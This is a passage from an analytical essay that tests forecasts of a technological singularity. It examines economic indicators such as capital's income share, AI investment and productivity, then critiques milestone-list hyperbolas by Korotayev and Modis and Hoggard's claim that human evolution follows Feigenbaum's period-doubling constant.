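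Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a monthly update of Nordhaus's approach, dropped the test of capital relative to output because its prediction is unclear. Capital might accumulate early in a transformation, but later each unit would produce more and more, so capital would fall relative to output. Nordhaus's own equations support this, because Y/K grows at the rate h once α is close to 1, and even quality-adjusted capital can then only keep pace with output. The negative result on this test is therefore weak evidence against an approaching singularity.

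### Which indicators have moved

Capital's share of income has continued to rise. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), workers in American nonfarm businesses received 52.7 per cent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. For the whole economy, Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half of all income.

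These records hardly change Nordhaus's date. If everything except pay counts as capital income, capital's share outside farming is 47.3 per cent, and if it rises by 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80 per cent in about 2096. Nordhaus warned that housing and measurement problems might explain much of the earlier rise.

Information capital's share has also risen. The Stanford lab finds that software and research make up a growing part of business assets. Information-processing equipment has recovered its early-2000s share of all equipment, reversing a decline that had surprised Nordhaus. But that share has only returned to its level of two decades ago, so progress toward dominance has been slow.

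Investment has changed most abruptly. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about 2.5 per cent of American GDP, or $840 billion a year. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that the planned expansion would average 3.6 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, more than the railway, electrification or telecommunications booms. Other private investment has fallen from 16.8 per cent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 per cent, so information capital's share should keep rising for a while.

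However, Furman simulated the boom in capital spending with the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy and found that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because the country imports most of the equipment. Including the effects of the stock market boom raised the figure to 0.6 per cent. His simulation covers only the extra spending, not any gains in productivity, which Nordhaus's supply route requires. Furman thinks such gains have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

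Productivity growth has risen since Nordhaus wrote. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle. The average since 1947 is 2.2 per cent, so growth has recovered from a slump but is not unusually high. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) attribute the pickup mainly to causes that predate generative AI. Software as a whole may have contributed more than generative AI. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) cite their own estimate that producing and using software accounts for about half of American labour productivity growth and half of its acceleration since 2017.

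In July 2026 the Stanford lab rated twelve indicators, including three of Nordhaus's. It found strong evidence of a transformation in two, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Four showed mild evidence and six were neutral, and the lab judged that nothing was decisive yet. The strong ratings are weaker evidence than they sound, because the lab compares current values with what would be likely if each series had stayed near its 2010 level. A series can therefore score "strong" just by continuing an old trend, as the lab says both of these do. Growth in output and productivity, which a singularity requires by definition, scored neutral.

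The elasticity of demand for computation remains uncertain. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, argues that it has been so close to 1 for decades that information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant. It may be higher for AI. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American spending on AI computing grew by over 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by over 2,000 per cent. Taken at face value, these figures mean that each year a dollar bought almost nine times as much AI as the year before and buyers still more than doubled their spending, which is consistent with an elasticity above 1. But much of the money comes from companies building ahead of demand, so the figures don't show how users would respond to lower prices alone.

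### Would the indicators give any warning?

The most serious objection to the tests is that a singularity might not show up in the statistics they use until shortly before it happens. As Nordhaus himself explains, output per pilot doubles when an aircraft's crew falls from two to one, but becomes infinite when it falls from one to none.

Suppose a product requires ten tasks, each taking an hour of human work, and machines take over these tasks one after another at almost no cost. Automating the first task raises output per hour of human work by 11 per cent. Automating the ninth doubles it, and automating the tenth removes the limit that human work places on output. Until then, the machines are so cheap that nearly all the income goes to the people doing the remaining tasks. Capital's share of income stays close to zero and then jumps to 100 per cent, so an economist who relied on it would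 get no warning.

Slow adjustment by firms can also hide how far capital will eventually replace labour. Bontadini and colleagues argue that companies have to reorganise their work before AI pays off, and that until they do, the split of income between capital and labour understates the eventual replacement.

A defender of the tests can reply that they work as a set. In the ten-task example, output per hour would have risen tenfold before the last task was automated, and no statistical office could overlook that. Over thirty years, such a rise would mean productivity growth of 8 per cent a year. This reply is convincing if automation takes decades, but much less so if it takes three years, because official figures are published late and then revised.

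Investment should be an earlier sign, because companies must build data centres and power supplies before they can use them. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter note that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, and argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. In their model, the investment projected up to 2027 would make sense if a boom raised the AI sector's productivity about 2.7-fold. But investment reflects what the companies expect, and they may be wrong. Quiggin thinks it somewhat more likely that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and that most of the money will be lost.

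The defender can also ask anyone who expects a sudden change to name an indicator that should move first. Without one, nobody can show that the forecast is wrong until its date arrives. The extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues includes such an indicator, although they offer the scenario as an illustration, not a forecast. In it, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent by 2030, or nearly 4 percentage points a year, about eight times the trend Nordhaus extrapolated. In the Bureau's narrower series, labour's share fell from 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to 52.7 in the third, which is still close to his trend.

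## Singularity dates computed from lists of historical milestones

Nordhaus worked with official statistics, most of which cover less than a century. Other forecasters have looked for acceleration over billions of years using only dates. They list major turning points from the origin of life to the internet, measure the gaps between them, and calculate when the shrinking gaps would reach zero.

### A date worked out by hand

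In *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, Andrey Korotayev reprints a list of milestones that the physicist Alexander Panov compiled in the early 2000s. The table shows the last eight entries, using the midpoint where Panov gives a range.

| Turning point | Date | Years to the next | Ratio to previous gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 8500 BC | 5,000 | |
| Cities, states and writing | 3500 BC | 2,850 | 0.57 |
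| Iron Age empires, new philosophies | 650 BC | 1,164 | 0.41 |
| Start of the Middle Ages | 515 | 985 | 0.85 |
| Printing and manufacture | 1500 | 335 | 0.34 |
| Mechanised industry, telegraph | 1835 | 115 | 0.34 |
| Information economy | 1950 | 41 | 0.36 |
| End of the communist bloc, global information | 1991 | | |

The gap between milestones fell from 5,000 years to 41 in six steps, an average ratio of 0.45 per step. If it keeps shrinking at that ratio, the next gaps will last 18, 8 and 4 years, and so on. These gaps add up to 41 × 0.45 / (1 − 0.45), or about 33 years, so they shrink to zero about 33 years after the last milestone, in 2024.

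Small changes in the calculation can shift this date substantially. Without the 1991 entry, the average ratio is 0.47 and the gaps shrink to zero in 2052. Using only the last three ratios gives a date of about 2013. Panov used the whole list, back to the origin of life, and got 2004. Forecasters usually estimate the ratio from the milestone dates, although Hoggard takes it from chaos theory.

When every gap is a fixed fraction q of the one before, the time left until the singularity is always the current gap divided by 1 − q. The rate at which milestones arrive, which is 1 divided by the gap, is therefore

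C / (T − t), where C = 1 / (1 − q)

and T is the date of the singularity. This is the hyperbolic case of the growth equation with B = 1, but the growing quantity is now the milestone rate.

### Kurzweil's charts and Korotayev's hyperbolas

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this kind of list famous. In *The singularity is near*, Kurzweil (2005) plotted the time from each milestone to the next, using milestones chosen by several authors. One chart used a list by the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who had reduced 302 dates from thirteen sources to 28 "canonical" milestones. Kurzweil expected the singularity in 2045, but AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces that date largely to an extrapolation of computer hardware. Errors in the milestone charts would therefore not change his date much.

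Kurzweil called the acceleration exponential. Korotayev pointed out in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018) that an exponential curve has no singularity and that a hyperbola fits the milestones far better. He fitted one to 27 of Modis's milestones and another to Panov's list:

- Modis's list: milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)
- Panov's list: milestones per year = 1.886 / (2027 − t)

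On the first curve, milestones arrive about once every thousand years around AD 29 and once every hundred years around 1829. Each curve accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in its list, but the rates in Modis's list span a factor of more than 100 million, so even large errors barely lower that figure. Individual gaps between milestones typically differ from the curve by about 20 per cent, and the gap between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens* is 54 per cent longer than the curve implies.

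The singularity date is much less certain than the shape of the curve. Moving the singularity by twenty years does not measurably change the time left at the Cambrian explosion, so only the last few milestones can determine the date. If we set the date at 2010 or 2050 and refit the constant to Modis's list, the total squared error (in the logarithms of the gaps) rises by only about 10 per cent. The two fitted dates also nearly match the one von Foerster found for population. Korotayev (2024) concedes in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* that this match involves "a very high degree of coincidence".

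### Korotayev's case for a slowdown

Korotayev reads the singularity around 2029 as a sign that technological acceleration must give way to a slowdown, which he thinks has already begun. He doesn't expect technology to speed up by orders of magnitude around that date. His main evidence is that population followed the same kind of hyperbola but left it in the early 1970s, half a century before the singularity. He also cites studies that find slower growth in the world economy and in science. Panov turned to studying the slowdown of scientific and technological growth after calculating his date of 2004.

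The comparison with population is weak support, because population growth slowed when families had fewer children, and inventions have no obvious counterpart to that. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, also argue that the two hyperbolas come from different processes. In their model, new things arise from combinations of existing ones. If M milestones have already happened and a combination of i of them succeeds with weight α^i, adding up all possible combinations gives a milestone rate of roughly

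ν (1 + α)^M,

where ν sets the time scale. Each milestone thus multiplies the rate by 1 + α, which is about 1.67 for Modis's list, and the rate follows a hyperbola. In their population model only pairs matter, and the population itself follows the hyperbola.

Bellina and colleagues add that the number of milestones becomes infinite only if time is continuous. When the model advances in discrete steps, it grows explosively but stays finite at every date. Because the two versions diverge near the singularity, they warn against using the fitted constants for long-term prediction.

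Korotayev may still be right about a slowdown, but his forecast is hard to check because he doesn't say how fast milestones should arrive during it.

### Modis's logistic curve

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) used the same list as Kurzweil but drew the opposite conclusion. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the complexity each one adds is inversely proportional to the gap that follows it. "Complexity" is therefore another name for the milestone rate, and nobody measured it separately.

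He fitted two curves to these values, using each milestone's position in the list instead of time. In the exponential version, each gap between milestones is 0.47 times the one before, so the curve is a hyperbola in calendar time, like Korotayev's. In the other version, accumulated complexity follows a logistic curve, so the gaps shrink until the midpoint and then lengthen. The fitted midpoint is around 1990.

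In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) uses an analogy from physics to argue that the complexity of the human world should rise and then fall, as complexity does when cream mixes into coffee. The separate layers and the final uniform mixture are both easy to describe, but the swirls in between are complicated. The comparison doesn't indicate when the peak should come, and it concerns closed systems, whereas the Earth constantly receives energy from the sun.

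The 2024 paper gives dates for the five milestones after the internet, which Modis places in 1995. The last column of the table shows when they would arrive if Korotayev's equation for the same list held exactly.

| Milestone after the internet | Modis, logistic | Modis, exponential | Korotayev's equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2033 | 2009 | 2011 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 | 2020 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 | 2024 |
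| Fourth | 2270 | 2020 | 2026 |
| Fifth | 2515 | 2021 | 2027 |

The 2002 paper gave 2038, 2083 and 2152 as the first three dates from the logistic model, apparently because the predicted gaps were counted from 2000 instead of 1995.

Modis wrote that none of the five exponential milestones had appeared, and suggested that a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and other fields might be the one due in 2033. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) then counted AI as a milestone that had arrived in 2023, ten years early. He also replaced the list with one of 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire and based on 128 suggestions, 25 of them from ChatGPT. Using the new list, he put the next milestone at 2050–2052. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) keeps a date around 2050 but calls the method a heuristic indicator.

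By Modis's own count, the logistic curve did best. It predicted 38 years between milestones and the exponential curve predicted 13, while the actual gap was 28. But his milestone for 2023 is "Artificial intelligence, big data, social media", and social media had spread around the world more than a decade earlier. If Modis had counted social media separately, the exponential curve's prediction of a milestone in 2009 could have counted as correct. Future tests will involve the same choice, because the rapid advances in AI since 2023 could count as part of one milestone or as several.

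### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

The logistic and exponential curves are nearly identical for most of Modis's list. The higher a logistic curve's ceiling, the longer it stays close to the exponential. The next table illustrates this with three quantities that start at 1 and initially double each period.

| Periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
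| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

After five periods, a ceiling of 1,000 has lowered the value by 3 per cent, too little to detect in data that scatter by 20 per cent. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that even perfect data may not reveal a ceiling. They consider a process that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, then slows. With ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, the curves are identical until the level reaches 0.25, so no earlier measurement can tell them apart.

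In Modis's 2002 fit, the approaching ceiling lowers the expected complexity by 9 per cent at the Renaissance, 18 per cent at the industrial revolution, 34 per cent at the start of modern physics and 56 per cent at the milestone for nuclear energy and DNA. Nearly all the evidence for a ceiling therefore comes from three or four gaps between milestones. The logistic curve fits noticeably better than the exponential, but Modis supplied most of the twentieth-century dates himself, because the other sources neglected that century, and he assigned their error margins arbitrarily.

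Modis's later fit shows that such data only loosely constrain the total complexity the curve can reach. When he added AI and shortened the list of milestones, this ceiling rose by 41 per cent and the shortest possible gap between milestones fell from 38 years to 26. The midpoint moved from about 1990 to about 2016, if we interpolate between milestones as he did in 2002.

Sandberg and colleagues found the same drift when they fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic. The estimated turning point stayed close to the forecast date until the real turning point arrived. They give predictions of "peak oil" as a historical example. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert expected world production to peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept announcing an imminent peak while production rose. Modis's peak may be another example, since it has stayed close to the present for more than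 twenty years.

### Does history accelerate, or only our lists of it?

People remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past. Someone compiling a list of milestones may therefore include one event from the last ten years, one from the last hundred and one from the last thousand, whatever the true pace of history. The gaps between events would then shrink towards the compiler's own time.

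The blogger Kevin Drum extended one of Kurzweil's charts to the present in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005) and found the singularity arriving at once instead of forty years later. Kurzweil answered that nobody can validly extend a chart with two logarithmic axes. He was right, because an axis that shows the logarithm of years before the present can never reach the present, but for the same reason such a chart can't supply a future date. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the writer Kevin Kelly added that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found a singularity then. Kurzweil replied in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) that by "singularity" he meant a horizon beyond which it is hard to see, and that nothing becomes infinite. This answers Kelly's complaint about infinity but leaves even less of the forecast to test.

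In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found that the main chapters of human history came at intervals that halved each time and converged on about 2040. He then raised an objection to his own list. A historian in 1525 who considered printing (about 1444), Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that would have seen the same halving and expected history to converge around 1540. Schmidhuber also disclosed that he was born in 1963 and would like to see the 2040 convergence.

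Suppose a compiler in 2000 chose 27 events spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, from 10 billion years ago to 5 years ago. The milestone rate would be 1.78 / (2000 − t). This curve has the same shape as Korotayev's and nearly the same constant, and it would result entirely from how the compiler spaced the events. Only the singularity date differs, mainly because the last gap in Modis's list is 45 years and even logarithmic spacing would have made it 28.

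Some of the finer detail in recent periods consists of steps in our own ancestry. Modis's entries between 55 million and 2 million years ago include the first primates, the first hominids, the first orangutans, the split between humans and chimpanzees, and the first stone tools. A list of steps in the history of beetles would have quite different gaps between milestones.

A null model could test how much of the pattern comes from selection:

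1. Simulate histories in which important events arrive at a constant rate.
2. Keep each event with a probability proportional to 1 divided by its age when the list is made.
3. Merge events that lie close together on a logarithmic scale.
4. Fit a hyperbola and record its date, its exponent and the quality of the fit.
5. Repeat this many times, for lists made in 1500, 1800, 1900 and 2000.

The third step matters because dates drawn at random would scatter around the hyperbola by a factor of two or three, far more than the real lists do. Modis similarly spaced out his milestones by sorting his 302 dates into intervals that widened into the past, with widths chosen so that each interval contained one cluster. If the acceleration is real, lists from old encyclopaedias should give roughly the same singularity date as modern ones, whereas the date should shift with the year of compilation if forgetting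 explains the acceleration.

Modis has tried simpler checks. In 2002 he fitted a list of 13 evolutionary transitions by Richard Coren and found a midpoint around 1860. He called this "exceptionally good agreement" with 1990, but a difference of 130 years is poor agreement for predicting a date. In 2025 he used only the 56 suggestions that appeared at least twice, which moved the next milestone from 2052 to 2050. Both checks vary the list, but neither simulates forgetting.

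Korotayev defends these calculations on the grounds that independent lists agree. He had strong doubts about how Modis and Panov chose and dated their milestones, and took the work seriously only after fitting both lists himself. Neither man knew of the other's work, and they shared no sources, since Modis used Western publications and Panov mostly Russian ones. Their entries for the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago match poorly, yet the hyperbolas fitted to the two lists are almost the same.

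This rules out copying, but it doesn't answer the objection. Two people who made their lists within a few years of each other and both remembered recent events in finer detail would also get similar hyperbolas.

Modis instead points out that only the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, influence his forecasts much, and he thinks it unlikely that society has forgotten anything of the highest importance since then. That is plausible, but the forecasts then depend mainly on six entries, which are also the ones most affected by his decisions about what to group together. For example, he counts electricity, the telephone, radio, cars and aeroplanes as one milestone.

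### A rule for counting milestones

These forecasts could become testable if forecasters agreed on a rule for counting milestones before the next one arrives. The rule would have to settle:

- how large an effect an event must have, for example how many people's work or communication it changes within twenty years
- whether its date is that of the invention or of widespread use
- how far apart two events must be to count separately
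- who decides, preferably people who don't know what the models predict

The same judges should first apply the rule to the past, so that the fitted list and the later observations use one standard.

Unlimited acceleration would then be quick to test. Korotayev's equation, taken literally, requires about one milestone as important as the internet every year by now, and several a year during 2028. Modis's forecast would take longer to test. The last gap between milestones was about a quarter shorter than he had predicted. If the next gap is also a quarter shorter than predicted, the next milestone would come in about 2043, so one in the 2030s would count against his forecast.

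Confirming Modis's logistic curve would be much harder. If milestones keep arriving every 41 years, the average since 1900, the next three will come in 2064, 2105 and 2146. Modis's fit to all 128 suggestions puts them in 2052, 2092 and 2163. The two forecasts don't differ clearly until the fourth milestone, which would come in 2187 with constant spacing and in 2310 according to Modis's fit.

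## Hoggard's claim that human evolution follows a period-doubling cascade

Modis, Panov and Korotayev used their lists of milestones to estimate how quickly the gaps between them shrink. Nicholas Hoggard (2024), in *How Chaos Theory Brings Order to the Evolution of Intelligence*, took the ratio from chaos theory instead. He argues that new ways of passing on information, from the copying of DNA to writing, have arrived at intervals that shrink each time by a factor of 4.669. This is Feigenbaum's constant, which describes how a large class of systems becomes chaotic. If Hoggard is right, the ratio is a mathematical constant, so forecasters can't adjust it to fit their milestones.

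### How cycles double

In May's insect population model, a population of x one year becomes m x(1 − x) the next. When m is between 1 and 3, the population settles at 1 − 1/m. If a storm pushes it slightly off that value, the deviation changes by a factor of about 2 − m each year. At m = 2.8 the factor is −0.8, so a surplus becomes a smaller shortage, then a still smaller surplus, and dies away. When m rises above 3, the factor passes −1, and small deviations grow until the population alternates between a high value and a low one.

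An ecologist who counted the insects only every second year would again see a steady number. But as m rises further, the factor for two-year deviations falls from 1 to −1, and each of the two values splits in two, as the single steady value did before. The cycle then takes four years. Cycles of 8, 16 and 32 years follow.

| Length of new cycle | Value of m where it appears | Gap since the previous doubling | Previous gap divided by this one |
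|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00000 | | |
| 4 | 3.44949 | 0.44949 | |
| 8 | 3.54409 | 0.09460 | 4.75 |
| 16 | 3.56441 | 0.02032 | 4.66 |
| 32 | 3.56876 | 0.00435 | 4.67 |

The last column tends to 4.6692. Since the gaps shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite range of m. The gaps after the last row add up to 0.00435 / (4.669 − 1), or about 0.0012, so the doublings accumulate at m = 3.56995, where chaos begins.

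In *Universal Behavior in Nonlinear Systems*, the physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum explains why very different systems share this number. The key feature they have in common is a rule whose graph rises and then folds back down. The graph of the two-year rule contains a small upside-down copy of the original hump, and this copy goes through the next doubling just as the original went through the first. The graph of the four-year rule contains an even smaller copy. When magnified, successive copies get closer to a single shape, which determines the ratio. That shape is the same for rules whose humps have an ordinary rounded top. A flatter top, shaped like x⁴, gives a ratio of about 7.3.

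According to *A very brief history of universality in period doubling*, the theory of universality in period doubling would have remained a curiosity for physicists without an experiment that Libchaber and Maurer published in 1981. In experiments of this kind, physicists heat a layer of fluid from below and watch the period of its oscillations double as they turn up the heat. They control the parameter (the heating) and can measure the oscillations directly.

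### Six teaching methods and a missing seventh

Hoggard's milestones come from work by the cognitive scientist Gärdenfors and the archaeologist Högberg. Their 2017 paper, *The Archaeology of Teaching and the Evolution of Homo docens*, ranks five forms of intentional teaching by how much they demand mentally of the teacher and learner: approving or disapproving, drawing attention, demonstrating, communicating concepts, and explaining how concepts are related. Their 2021 chapter, *Evolution of intentional teaching*, adds narrating. Gärdenfors and Högberg suggest that our ancestors acquired these methods in that order.

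In 2017, Gärdenfors and Högberg tied only two of the teaching methods to particular tools. They argue that Oldowan stone flaking requires teaching by demonstration, because the maker has to strike each flake so that the stone is still fit for the next. They also argue that late Acheulean hand-axes require the teaching of concepts, because the maker prepares the edge before striking it, and a beginner who only watches can't see why. Hoggard needed a date for every method, but teaching leaves no fossils, so he paired each method with a skill, assumed that the two appeared together, and dated the skill.

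The six dates gave four ratios between successive gaps: 24.5, 4.7, 5.7 and 4.5. Because the first was far too large, Hoggard concluded that an event was missing and added tool transfer, in which a parent gives its young a tool. Primatologists had described this in 2016 as a form of teaching among chimpanzees. His reasoning had some merit, since a perfect cascade with one event missing would show a ratio of about 26 at that point.

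| Teaching method | Evidence for the date | Years ago | Hoggard's predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving or disapproving | Forerunners of mammals sharing burrows | 252–259 million | 252 million |
| Tool transfer | Tool use among primates | 40–56 million | 53 million |
| Drawing attention | Toolmaking by both humans and orangutans | 12–16 million | 11 million |
| Demonstrating | Oldowan stone tools | 2.55–2.60 million | 2.57 million |
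| Communicating concepts | Spears with stone heads | 450,000–550,000 | 502,000 |
| Explaining relationships | Tools for making clothes | 90,000–120,000 | 106,000 |
| Narrating | Domestication of the dog | 20,000–26,000 | 25,000 |

With tool transfer included, the ratios are 5.85, 3.58, 4.72, 5.69 and 4.49. Hoggard fitted an exponential curve to the gaps and found that they shrink by a factor of 4.735 on average, 1.4 per cent more than Feigenbaum's constant. He calls this very strong evidence of a cascade.

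Two of the predicted dates don't follow from his fitted curve. The curve puts narrating at about 22,400 years ago, not 25,000, which is still within the range for the dog. But it puts demonstration at 2.38 million years ago, not 2.57 million, so a prediction that appeared to match is off by about 7 per cent.

### Back to the Big Bang and forward to writing

Hoggard extended the curve backwards and got a date of 1.22 billion years ago for sexual reproduction and complex multicellular life. The fossils he uses are 1.17 to 1.22 billion years old. The next two dates on the curve are too early, with the first cells at 5.67 billion years ago, before the Earth existed, and the Big Bang at 26.8 billion years ago, nearly twice the age of the universe.

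Hoggard replies that the ratios in a cascade often differ from 4.669 at first and then converge on it. The logistic map gives a way to check this. His diagram places the Big Bang at m = 0, the first cells at m = 1 (where a population can first sustain itself), and multicellular life at m = 3 (the first doubling). The table compares the gap before each event with the gap after it, using the midpoints of most of his date ranges.

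| Event between the two gaps | Ratio in the logistic map | Ratio from Hoggard's dates |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | 0.50 | 3.5 |
| Multicellular life | 4.45 | 3.0 |
| Approving or disapproving | 4.75 | 4.5 |
| Tool transfer | 4.66 | 5.9 |
| Drawing attention | 4.67 | 3.6 |
| Demonstrating | 4.67 | 4.7 |
| Communicating concepts | 4.67 | 5.7 |
| Explaining relationships | 4.67 | 4.5 |
| Narrating | 4.67 | 4.5 |

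Another map could have different early ratios, and Hoggard leaves the search for a suitable one to future research. But the later ratios should have converged. Feigenbaum notes that they typically agree with the constant to several significant figures after a few doublings, whereas Hoggard's still vary between 3.6 and 5.9. Errors in the dates could account for most of that scatter, but then the dates are too imprecise to show any convergence.

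The forward extrapolation looks better, but its precision depends on an assumption that the data don't require. Hoggard predicts writing 4,734 years before 2000, and he dates the first coherent written texts to between 4,500 and 4,600 years before 2000. His calculation assumes that the whole series ends in 2000, so the gaps after writing must add up to exactly the time left until then. If we instead start from the domestication of the dog and subtract the next gap on his curve, about 17,700 years, writing could have appeared anywhere from 2,300 to 8,300 years ago, a range wide enough to make the match much less impressive.

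The same calculation implies further milestones around the years 1000, 1789, 1955 and 1990. Hoggard doesn't list them and says that dates after the invention of writing are still under investigation. They could easily be matched now to movable type in China in the 1040s, the optical telegraph in the 1790s, electronic computers, and the World Wide Web, but that list is unpersuasive because it leaves out Gutenberg's press, the telephone, radio and television.

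### Were the events picked to fit?

Hoggard rejects the charge of cherry-picking. He notes that Gärdenfors and Högberg drew up their list of events for other reasons and mention no mathematical pattern. He adds that the first fit failed, which would be unlikely if someone had chosen the events to match 4.669.

This is a good defence of the original six methods, but it doesn't cover the seventh, which Hoggard looked for because the ratio was wrong, or the dates, most of which he chose himself. For parental care he had two candidate fossils, the group of burrowing animals in the table and an adult and a young reptile that died under the same tree more than 306 million years ago. He thought the reptiles were weaker evidence because they might only have been sheltering from a storm, and wrote that he could "exercise some discretion and choose the event that best suits the theory". Using the older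 reptile fossil would have raised the average ratio to 4.9.

The hand-axes pose a similar problem. Gärdenfors and Högberg mention hand-axes from Konso, Ethiopia, that are about 850,000 years old and seem to show the same edge preparation, although nobody had studied their manufacture in detail. Dating the communication of concepts to 850,000 years ago changes the last two ratios among the teaching methods from 5.7 and 4.5 to 2.3 and 9.1.

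Yet the average ratio would fall only to 4.5, because it depends much more on the number of events in the list than on their dates. The gaps between teaching methods shrink from about 208 million years for the first to 82,000 years for the last, a factor of roughly 2,500. Over five steps, that is a factor of 4.8 per step. Four steps would give 7.1 and six would give 3.7. So once Hoggard had added a seventh event, the average was almost certain to be near 4.7. If tool transfer had appeared at any time between 30 and 200 million years ago, the fitted ratio would still have been between 4.5 and 4.9, although the individual ratios would have been more uneven.

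Other lists covering similar time spans give different ratios. In Modis's list, the gaps shrink by a factor of about 2.1. Keeping only every second milestone would square that factor, giving about 4.5. *Interpreting "big history" as complex adaptive system dynamics* lists 18 transitions from 15 billion to 50 years ago, with a factor of about 3. It also mentions Feigenbaum's number, but in relation to increases in energy use per person, not the spacing of dates.

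With only six gaps, the 95 per cent range for Hoggard's ratio runs from about 4.4 to 5.1, so his data can't distinguish Feigenbaum's constant, 4.669, from 4.5 or 5. Even if the cascade is real, his estimate came within 1.4 per cent of the constant partly by luck. If the ratios of such lists were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 2 and 10, about one list in ten would be compatible with the constant, even if no one added an event or chose between fossils.

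The even spacing of the dates is harder to dismiss, because it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the five dates between parental care and the dog had fallen at random on a logarithmic scale, the probability that every gap between neighbouring dates was at least as large as Hoggard's smallest gap would be less than 1 in 1,000. But dividing a long history into distinct stages, with finer detail towards the present, also tends to produce this kind of spacing, so it is weak evidence for chaos theory in particular.

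### The parameter and the missing oscillations

Even a much better fit would leave a gap in the argument. Feigenbaum's ratio applies to values of m, and dates show the same ratio only if m rises at a constant rate. Hoggard takes m to be the growth rate of biomass and assumes that it rises with complexity and that complexity rises with time, but says these quantities only need to increase together.

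An increasing m doesn't guarantee that the gaps between dates shrink by a factor of 4.669. If its rise slows near the onset of chaos, so that the remaining distance shrinks with the square of the remaining time, the gaps shrink by a factor of 2.16, the square root of 4.669. Other rising curves give other ratios. Hoggard has a better point when he adds that shorter gaps cover smaller pieces of a curve, and that small pieces look straight. This is true if the curve is smooth and doesn't level off at the onset of chaos. For the gaps he fitted, though, m must have risen at about the same speed per year among the early mammals as among people in the last ice age, and nobody has measured how fast it rose in either period.

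It isn't even clear that m rose. Bacteria can double in well under an hour, while a human population needs decades. Measuring growth per generation instead of per year doesn't help the claim much, since many fish lay thousands of eggs and apes usually have one baby at a time.

A real cascade would also produce oscillations. When m is 3.5, May's insects cycle through the same four population sizes, and each further doubling would double the cycle's length. Hoggard acknowledges that ecologists have not found period doubling in real ecosystems, possibly because random disturbances and immigration disrupt it. He says this need not be a concern, since rising complexity may produce new adaptations anyway and a related kind of cascade, without exact periods, can follow the same constant. But the constant describes the points at which a cycle changes, and without an observed cycle, there is no independent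 evidence that a new teaching method was such a point.

The paper also doesn't discuss whether each cycle has time to repeat before the next doubling. If multicellular life was the first doubling, writing was the ninth, and one full cycle now takes 512 steps. If each step is a human generation of 25 years, a cycle takes 12,800 years, nearly three times as long as writing has existed. With one-year steps, the present cycle would have had time to repeat. But after the next milestone a cycle would take 1,024 years, and on a middle estimate the following milestone would come after about 850 years, before one cycle had finished. In a laboratory, physicists can hold the parameter fixed and wait for the cycle to settle. When the parameter keeps changing, the cycles get longer as the time between doublings gets shorter, so the cascade can't continue to its accumulation point.

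### Between 1660 and 3300

We can work out when the doublings would accumulate if the constant were exact. We assume writing began 4,550 years before 2000. If G is the gap between narrating and writing, the gaps after writing add up to G / 3.669. Hoggard dates narrating by the domestication of the dog, which happened between about 20,000 and 26,000 years ago.

| Date of narrating | Next milestone | The one after | Accumulation date |
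|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 years ago | 760 | 1470 | 1660 |
| 23,000 years ago | 1400 | 2250 | 2480 |
| 26,000 years ago | 2040 | 3030 | 3300 |

The theory therefore doesn't determine whether the accumulation point is more than three centuries behind us or nearly thirteen centuries ahead. Even the next milestone after writing may not have happened yet. It is also unclear what anyone would notice at the accumulation date, because only the number of doublings becomes infinite then, rather than a quantity as in the growth equation. Hoggard expects biomass to fluctuate afterwards without a repeating pattern, while its maximum keeps rising for a few billion years.

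A later version could be tested if it predicted the date of the next event, with an error band, and gave a rule in advance for recognising the event. Hoggard also wants a clear definition, but he asks for one that "fits only the events within the cascade and excludes all other events". Choosing the definition that way would guarantee the fit. The later version should also specify which population oscillates, how long its cycle lasts now, and how to measure m.

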